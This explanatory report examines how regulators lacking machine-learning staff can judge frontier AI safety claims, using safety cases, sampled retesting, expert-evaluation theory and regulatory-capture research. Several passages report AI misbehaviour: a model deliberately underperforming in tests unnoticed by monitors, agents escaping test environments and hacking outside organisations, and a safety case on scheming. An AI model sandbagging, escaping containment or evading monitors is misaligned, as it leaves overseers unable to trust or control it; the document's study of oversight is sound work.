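# How regulators without in-house machine-learning expertise can credibly oversee frontier AI

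## Which AI safety claims regulators must judge and what they lack

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. Anthropic, one of the few companies that make such models, released a new one in November 2026 under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, offered to organisations that apply to use it for beneficial work in those fields (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

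Selling a model this way depends on judgements about what it can do, how well its safeguards hold and how much danger remains. A developer's statement on any of these is a safety claim. Governments increasingly have to decide whether to believe such claims, and most of the authorities that must do so are non-specialist regulators, which have legal power over AI developers but few or no staff able to reproduce the developers' technical work. The developer knows more about its system than the regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry, and it controls much of what the regulator can learn. Regulators of aircraft, banks and car engines have had the same disadvantage for decades.

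### Three kinds of safety claim

Some claims are that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company determined that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". CB-2 is its label for a model that could stand in for the few world-class specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. (A lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons, and Anthropic treats the model as having reached it.)

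That sentence rests on several tests. Specialists in virology and in biological and chemical defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and scored its contribution from 0 to 4. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders then assessed whether generalists with the model matched specialists. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied an RNA design problem and the results of 57 skilled people who had tried it. For much of the testing, Anthropic used a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is. To repeat these tests, a regulator would need similar experts, access to the version without safeguards, and probably weeks. Computing power would be easier to obtain, because querying a finished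 model takes less of it than training one.

It is also harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that it has one. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its own risk policy, in an unreleased model called Astra. Within weeks, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. That one attack was enough to establish the capability, but a hundred failed attempts would not have ruled it out, because the testers may have used poor methods or the model may have held back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, though this finding came from experiments that pushed the model to evade them.

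Regulators must also judge claims that safeguards work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. As part of the evidence, it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a simulated test that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

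The significance of the 91.5% figure depends on which jailbreaks are in the set, and OpenAI chose them. The remaining 8.5% got past the model's own refusals, so the other layers (classifiers that watch for abuse, and later detection of suspicious accounts) would have to catch them. A checker therefore has to attack the whole product as customers will get it. This requires skilled human attackers and automated attackers that can use a lot of computing power, and they have to repeat the work whenever the company adjusts a filter or somebody invents a new attack. OpenAI published its judgement on 1 September, promised fuller test results at launch, and launched on 3 September, so an authority without earlier access would have had two days to check the product before launch.

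The broadest claims are that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a long argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that the company's controls would probably limit the harm if it occurred. In the September system card, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", having become less confident after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

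No single experiment could confirm an argument like that. Part of it rests on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes. To reproduce that evidence, an outsider would need to train models, which takes computing power closer to a developer's than to a regulator's. Other parts rest on how the company monitors its staff's use of the models, isolates the models during tests and protects them from theft. These are internal practices, and they can change after the report is published. The last step, deciding whether "low" is low enough, is hardly technical. A legislature or regulator can do that without machine-learning staff, provided it can trust the earlier steps.

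### What a regulator may lack

People who say that a regulator lacks expertise may have quite different gaps in mind, and the remedy for one does little for another.

Regulators most obviously lack the skill to run tests, which includes inventing new ones, because tests of frontier models become outdated quickly. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, OpenAI built a new test because it worried that the model had seen the material before. The new test used 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A regulator with only the older test would have learned little more than that Astra was very good.

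Regulators also need the skill to interpret results. Even if Anthropic had handed over every score behind its CB-2 judgement, somebody would still have had to weigh them to reach a conclusion. The biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In the crop-disease exercise, the graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. A worried reader could take that as a sign that the model replaces scarce expertise. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's lack of original ideas, its poor strategic judgement and its habit of making mistakes that only experts catch, and admitted "some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic had already called the same judgement about the previous model in the series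 "much less clear" than before.

A regulator without a laboratory could still ask useful questions about tests it could never run, if it had a few people able to assess a developer's reasoning. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique, examined Anthropic's reasoning and urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, expand its trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

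Neither skill helps much without access to the facts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is among the most skilled outside evaluators. Yet for its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) could use the model through a programming interface, and otherwise had a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher and some other information that Anthropic chose to provide. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off the final text. METR pointed readers to a later assessment for which it had seen far more internal information.

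Some of the most important facts concern how the developer behaves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that managers had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier and that executives had pressed for faster testing. No test of the model would have revealed this, but inspectors in any field routinely use documents, interviews and protected whistleblowers to find such facts. A non-specialist authority with a legal right to demand documents may therefore be better placed to find them than a brilliant evaluator without that right.

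Some scholars see the knowledge gap as a reason not to create special rules for AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that agencies cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing information they would need, that they turn to the industry's own experts for guidance, and that the largest firms end up shaping the rules. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm and fraud, which courts develop case by case. The problems Dickinson describes are hard to dispute, but a court deciding whether a developer was careless also knows less than the developer, and it decides only after the damage. A court can, however, compel disclosure. *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, an opinion piece in The Regulatory Review by two people at the company Norm Ai, instead responds to the gap by calling on agencies to hire more engineers and AI researchers.

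### What makes oversight credible

Oversight is credible when the regulator is likely to detect a false or mistaken safety claim, free to say so, and able to act on it.

An authority with any two of these can still fail without the third. Suppose a developer falsely claims that its safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. An authority with good testers and no ties to the company finds the flaw, but it has no say over the release, so it publishes a warning and the model goes on sale. An authority with the same testers and a veto also finds the flaw, but it withholds the report because its leaders depend on the company's goodwill for their budget or their next jobs. An independent authority with a veto but no testers misses the flaw and approves the model in good faith.

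The last case is the most likely one for a non-specialist regulator, and new legislation alone does not fix it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a proposed requirement for government testing "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", referring to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing body. If CAISI cannot keep pace with every frontier release, the requirement has little force.

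### Who holds which powers in December 2026

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after agents at both companies escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, though the Commission confirms only that it is assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the law covers such escapes.

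In the United States, the binding statutes aimed at frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and its duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both laws count it as a critical incident when a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The laws therefore entitle the states to some of the information they need, but neither requires a government test before release.

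The United Kingdom has no dedicated AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models but cannot stop a company from releasing one.

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, security agencies test models' hacking ability with a classified benchmark. Participating developers give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch the agency's errors.

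In September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it. The companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

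"Voluntary" may understate what Washington can do. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's archive page, records that access to those two models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a government export-control directive. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest, describes the administration making incident reports compulsory in October but mentions no penalties. The digest is thin evidence for so large a change.

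Congress has passed none of the bills that would establish federal AI oversight in law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared House committees and none had reached the floor. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals for frontier AI as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

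| Proposal | Backers | Who would test | Distinctive powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, developer liability, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

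The original FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July and Trahan cosponsored, already included independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

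The proposals differ most on who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. The government would then have to find and keep the testers.

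## How a non-specialist can test an expert's claim

Someone who cannot answer a technical question may still be able to judge the people who claim to answer it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no usable opinions in their field. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, but Goldman thought a novice could sometimes have good reasons for it. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third-party assessments of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records.

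Unlike Goldman's novice, who hears from two rival experts, a regulator often hears from only one, the developer, and has to find the second itself. But it may have the power to demand evidence, which a juror listening to rival expert witnesses lacks.

### Five kinds of evidence about a weapons claim

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and a critic disagrees.

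Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which a novice cannot check, and exoteric ones, which a novice can. For example, "The model's protocol would fail at the third step" is esoteric, while "The testers used the version without safeguards" is exoteric because an official with access to the records could confirm it. The important premises are usually esoteric, so the novice can seldom follow the argument to its conclusion, but can still watch how the debate goes. If the critic answers each of the developer's points and the developer never answers the critic's, the critic may well know more. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression, and a large developer has the money to coach its witnesses extensively.

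Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems, as Goldman shows using probability theory. Suppose an evaluator would call a model safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% of the time if it were dangerous. A verdict of "safe" is then three times as likely if the model is safe, so a regulator that started at even odds should now be 75% confident that it is. If a second evaluator with the same error rates works independently and agrees, the ratio rises to nine and the confidence to 90%. But if the second evaluator would agree with the first equally often whether the model was safe or dangerous, the confidence stays at 75%, however many such evaluators sign the report. Evaluators who all reuse the developer's questions and grading scheme are close to this second case.

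In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The sum above holds for the case described, but a regulator will find it hard to know how close its own evaluators are to that case.

Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider the basic methods and facts. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that somebody can spot a bad protocol, but little evidence that they can get a language model to do its best work. This is presumably why Anthropic paired its biologists with experts in using language models.

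To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could come from companies choosing to fund research on their more promising drugs. Every developer has an interest in releasing its model, so this evidence is a reason to trust all developers' safety claims less, but it doesn't help a regulator identify the false ones. Considering interests is more useful when a company says something that hurts it. Anthropic's admission that its judgement on biological weapons had become "much less clear" is easier to believe than a reassurance would be. Goldman also points out that a whole field can share a bias, for instance when researchers exaggerate their findings to attract funding. This could apply to outside evaluators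 of AI, who also need funding.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess now can become one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. An attack would settle the weapons claim, but years without one would not prove much, since such attacks were already rare. A regulator therefore has to look at the developer's record on smaller questions that are settled sooner.

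### How much the regulator itself must know

All of this takes some knowledge of the field. For example, someone has to notice that two evaluations share a question set and understand why that matters.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise, which helps clarify how much knowledge is enough. Contributory expertise is the skill and tacit knowledge needed to take part fully in an activity, such as running experiments in a specialised science, according to a review of their later book in American Scientist (2008). Interactional expertise is the ability to speak a discipline's language without being able to practise it, as a University of Waterloo research group explains in CoLab's *Interactional Expertise*. An official would need contributory expertise to design a new test of a model's biological skills, but could use interactional expertise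 alone to ask why the graders knew which plans came from the model, follow the answer, and recognise an evasive one. Most of the interpreting that regulators need requires only interactional expertise. It probably comes from long contact with practitioners, and because AI changes so fast, it would quickly become outdated without that contact.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies a similar idea to companies that run nuclear sites. These companies buy a lot of specialist work from contractors, and ONR expects each of them to be an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the ability to know when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards for it, supervise it, and judge whether to accept the result. If contractors prepare a safety analysis, the company must be able to check that they are qualified,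 that their method is appropriate, and that they used the right data and assumptions. It must also understand the limits of the analysis and be able to challenge it, but it does not need to be able to do the detailed analysis itself.

Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can test how well a company oversees its contractors by asking how it wrote the specification, why it chose the contractor and how it decided that the work was good enough. They also check whether the company relies on the knowledge of one person who might leave. ONR's guide links poor decisions about contractors to accidents including the 2005 Buncefield oil depot explosion and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

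ONR wrote the standard for companies, but it would also work well as a minimum for an AI regulator. A regulator that commissions a test of a model's hacking ability should be able to say what the test must cover, how much computing power the model should have and what result would change its decision. Otherwise, it cannot know whether it got what it paid for. A regulator's position is also harder than a customer's, because much of the work it has to judge comes from a company it neither hired nor supervised.

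### Making the company prove its claim

A regulator that cannot build a safety argument itself can require the company to build one, usually as a safety case, which is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and 1992 regulations require them for offshore oil and gas installations. Most conditions in a British nuclear licence set goals and let the company decide how to meet them, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guidance to inspectors. The company writes and owns the case, and ONR's inspectors assess it.

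Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through what one might look like for an AI assistant that has dangerous knowledge but also has safeguards. It goes roughly like this:

1. The developer states a top claim: with its safeguards, the assistant does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, for example a number of deaths a year.
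2. It splits the claim into smaller ones that would together make it true. The assistant can add to the danger only by helping novices along one particular route, the safeguards keep that help small, and the safeguards will stay in place.
3. It splits these again until it reaches claims that somebody can test. One is that the people hired to attack the safeguards are more capable than the novices they stand in for. Another is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.
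4. It attaches evidence. The hired attackers' results show how many harmful requests they got answered for each hour spent. A mathematical model combines this with experts' estimates of how much time novices would be willing to spend, and turns it into an estimate of harm.
5. It states what it will do if the estimate rises after release, such as repairing a filter or restricting access.

A non-specialist can question the assumptions in such a document. The second step, for example, assumes that only novices matter, where a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An official who knows no biology can still ask what a trained biologist with a larger budget could do.

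The safety case format also determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the regulator had to prove danger, the model would go on sale in most doubtful cases, because a dangerous ability is so hard to rule out. Under a safety case regime, the developer has to make the argument, and a gap in it is a reason to refuse. This works only if the regulator can refuse. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a division of labour in which the developer prepares the case, an independent third party reviews it, and a company board or a regulator decides. A board has an incentive to approve the case, because rejecting it would delay the company's own product.

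### When the safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers who used the aircraft had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal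 one, had not been properly dealt with. Everyone had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the result was what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety".

Auditors did not prevent this, because audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. Doing so is tempting for any non-specialist, because it is easy to check that a document has every required chapter. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases. The nuclear industry also still has a paperwork problem. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (June 2026) announced a single guide to replace two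 older ones, partly to help companies return their safety cases to practical use.

There is little evidence that safety cases improve safety. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little proof of their value as a regulatory tool. Wilkinson, who reviewed one critic's work for the US Chemical Safety Board, replied that North Sea data did not support such a negative view and that the critic had focused too much on the Nimrod aircraft.

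In 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit safety cases for a frontier model, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. That would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months examining the argument and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

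Several of their findings required no machine-learning expertise. The case did not define "severe harm". It covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment. The reviewers wrote that they could have sent the case back early on such grounds if they had been in close contact with the company.

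The reviewers also looked for counter-examples in ordinary news. DeepMind had assumed that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, even though nobody had hidden anything. Losses were estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The reviewers' other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because it falls short of their own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion.

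Judging the tests took more skill. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini was not very stealthy on DeepMind's chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would not be stealthy in real use. All six reviewers had strong technical backgrounds, though for some it was their first safety case. Four person-months is also a long time compared with the two days between OpenAI's judgement on Astra's safeguards and the launch.

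Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, have a more basic objection. Most safety cases for frontier AI argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the tests only confirm this. Feakins and colleagues think a proper case for an AI model would start before training, with choices such as which data to leave out. That would make the case more convincing, but also longer and harder for a small regulator to read.

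Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that, because AI can now write safety documents, a coherent safety case may no longer show that any human understood the system. They propose testing whether the person who makes the safety decision can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise it when new evidence arrives. The person would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have written such tests for the managers of a fictional robotics company but have not yet given them to anyone.

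### Repeating a sample of the tests

A regulator can also check a developer's reported results by having someone independent, such as a contractor, repeat some of them. Researchers used this method, called a back-check, on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator picks which results to repeat at random, after the developer has submitted everything, so that the developer cannot take special care over those results.

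If 5% of the submitted results are false, the chance that *k* randomly chosen results are all sound is 0.95^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false result by repeating *k* of them is therefore 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is about 64% for 20 repeats and 90% for 45. This calculation assumes that there are many results to choose from and that repeating a false result always exposes it. The last column of the table drops the second assumption, because language models give different answers from one run to the next and a modest exaggeration can be mistaken for random variation.

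| Results repeated | 5% are false | 1% are false | 5% are false, but a repeat exposes only half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 40% |
| 45 | 90% | 36% | 68% |
| 90 | 99% | 60% | 90% |
| 230 | over 99% | 90% | over 99% |

The number of repeats needed depends on how common false results are, and hardly at all on the total number of results, so a back-check can stay small even when a developer submits thousands. It catches widespread cheating much better than a single lie. If only one of 100 results is false, say the one on biological weapons, 20 random repeats have only a 20% chance of including it. A sensible regulator would always repeat the few results its decision depends on and sample the rest. Even 45 random repeats without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 6% of all results being false.

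Repeating a test will not reveal a flaw that every repeat shares. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that an AI agent's measured ability changes when testers raise the limit on the computing power it can use. Tests with a low limit may therefore understate the danger. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a developer sets the limit too low in every test and the contractor copies its settings, all 45 repeats will match and the conclusion will still be wrong. The repeats would also match on a wrong conclusion if the model deliberately underperformed whenever it detected a test.

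A test can also be accurate but measure the wrong ability. Nobody can safely test a model by letting people build a weapon with it, so developers use substitutes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls these "proxy" tasks and treats poor performance on them as evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. But a model might fail a written biology exam and still be good at diagnosing why an experiment went wrong, which could be what an attacker needs. A back-check would confirm the exam score without revealing this problem. A safety case should therefore explain how the test task relates to the danger.

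### Other checks that need little specialist skill

A developer can commit to a threshold before it runs the test. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer sets its limit on expected harm first and does not release the assistant if the estimate is higher. An official can then check the date on the commitment and compare the estimate with the limit. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate would mean more to an outsider if OpenAI had first published the rate it considered necessary. But choosing the limit is a judgement, and the estimate depends partly on experts' guesses. A company can also keep adjusting the model to the test until it passes. Anthropic states its threshold for novel weapons in words, which is harder to game but leaves the company to decide whether the model has crossed it.

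The regulator can pay someone to argue the other side. Barrett's team set out to show that Gemini was unsafe, to counter the natural bias of people who write a case for their own system, and produced three detailed arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. The non-specialist then hears from two experts, as Goldman's novice does. But a competent opponent will find faults in any argument about a system this complicated, and somebody still has to decide which ones are serious. The opponent also needs access to the system, and people with the right skills may have worked for the developer or hope to.

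If a developer makes predictions, anyone can score them against what happens. For example, a developer might forecast a 10% chance that outsiders will find a general way around its safeguards within a month of release. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If outsiders do find a way, the developer scores 0.81, whereas a rival that said 60% scores 0.16. One poor score could be bad luck, but fifty forecasts would show whether a company is habitually overconfident. The regulator should pick the questions, because companies would choose easy ones. A good record on safeguards is little evidence that a company can forecast catastrophes, which are too rare to score.

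Incident reports show what happened outside the test. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and anyone who took the reports of those leaks seriously could have questioned the safety case without being an aircraft engineer, but people had got used to the leaks. Reports of the kind that California's SB 53 requires arrive only after the event, and only if the company notices it and classes it as reportable. The number of reports is also easy to misread, because a developer that monitors its models carefully will have more to report than a careless one.

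Employees may know about problems that never appear in a report, as some at OpenAI reportedly did before the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator can use a tip from one of them to decide which documents to demand. SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers from retaliation if they report serious dangers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. But an employee may have incomplete information, hold a grudge or be wrong. If the complaint is that a test was badly designed, the regulator still has to weigh one expert against another. Employees' silence is also poor evidence of safety, because those who own shares in the company or want to keep working in a small industry have reasons to keep quiet.

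## What regulatory capture is and how it is measured

A regulator may know all these ways of checking a claim and still not use them, or use them and then go easy on the company. One possible reason is regulatory capture, in which an industry, through its actions or influence, consistently steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he wrote that industries acquire their regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit (quoted in Dickinson). In this classic version, established firms want strict rules, such as licensing, because these keep out new competitors. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that most commentators on AI governance still use the term this way. But an industry can also gain from weak rules,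 or from strict rules that nobody enforces. In Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, most interviewees feared that AI companies would secure weak regulation or none.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a stricter test for capture than whether a rule suits an industry. Anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted to bring this about. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Carpenter as arguing that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not prove capture.

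Suppose an AI regulator cuts its testing period for new models from 60 days to 10 after developers complain. The developers got what they asked for, but a critic who calls this capture would still have to show that longer tests served the public better. The developers would reply that delays keep useful medical tools from patients. The critic would also need evidence, such as emails or minutes, that the complaints influenced the decision, because the regulator might have cut the period after noticing that its testers never found anything after the tenth day.

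For AI, people disagree even about what the public interest is. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

### Money, information and outlook

Material capture works through money and jobs. Companies can make political donations, threaten to take their investment elsewhere, or offer the prospect of a well-paid job. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it.

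Information capture is the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for the advantage that well-resourced participants gain by submitting more technical material than anyone else can absorb. Wei and colleagues use it more broadly, to include a company's influence over which facts officials see and which problems they think about. This can happen without dishonesty. For example, a regulator with no jailbreaks of its own could easily end up discussing Astra's safety entirely in terms of the jailbreaks that OpenAI chose.

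Cultural capture, which James Kwak described in the same book as Carpenter, occurs when regulators adopt an industry's assumptions because they identify with its people, know them socially or look up to them. For example, an official who is awed by a developer's scientists may be too embarrassed to keep asking a basic question. A ban on gifts would not prevent this.

Lack of expertise makes information capture more likely. An official who cannot rerun a test has to ask the company what the result means. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) lists dependence on the industry's information among the subtler routes to capture, along with lobbying and overlapping professional networks. Officials who feel unqualified may also be more likely to defer to people of higher status.

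Hiring experts reduces that dependence, but the experts may bring the industry's outlook with them. *Both eyes open* (2023) warns that regulators and companies often draw on the same people, which can lead to self-serving group-think about the risks. Someone who has spent five years at a frontier developer may regard its way of testing as normal and never ask whether the tests should have started before training, but they also know where a developer's evidence is likely to be weak. Regulators can reduce this risk of cultural capture by hiring from several places, so that colleagues from other backgrounds can challenge an expert's blind spots. Doing without experts would be worse, because the regulator would struggle with every technical argument.

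### What people mistake for capture

A regulator that accepts a weak safety claim may simply have found the evidence convincing. If so, its staff should be able to give reasons an outside expert would take seriously, and they should sometimes rule against the same company. Agreement with a developer is suspicious mainly when it doesn't depend on the evidence.

The regulator may also have lacked the staff to test the models properly. Two testers with twelve models to examine will miss things, however independent they are. If understaffing was the cause, the regulator's decisions should improve when it gets more staff.

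Elected leaders may have told the regulator to put economic growth first. Voters may dislike that policy, but a government is entitled to choose it. A White House instruction to CAISI, the US testing body, would be political direction of this kind, unless the companies had lobbied for it. In that case, the capture would have happened in the White House, and an investigator who looked only at CAISI would miss it.

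Pressure on regulators can also come from outside the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, teachers, media companies and many others, who might want an AI regulator to be stricter than the public interest requires. Some definitions of capture, including the one in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), cover such groups as well as the regulated industry.

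The right remedy depends on the cause. More money for testing will not help much if senior officials hope for jobs at the developers. If the problem is a shortage of staff, a ban on such jobs could make it worse, because fewer specialists would apply to the regulator.

### The same banks under two supervisors

American bank supervision offers a rare chance to test these explanations against data. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Simply comparing the ratings that supervisors give would be misleading, because banks can choose their charter and so, to some extent, their supervisor, and a supervisor that gives low ratings may just have weaker banks.

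*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by using a rotation that followed a 1994 law. State and federal supervisors took turns examining the same bank, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The timetable did not depend on the bank's health, so if federal examiners consistently gave the same banks worse marks, the difference had to come from the supervisors, or from how banks behaved when they knew which supervisor was coming.

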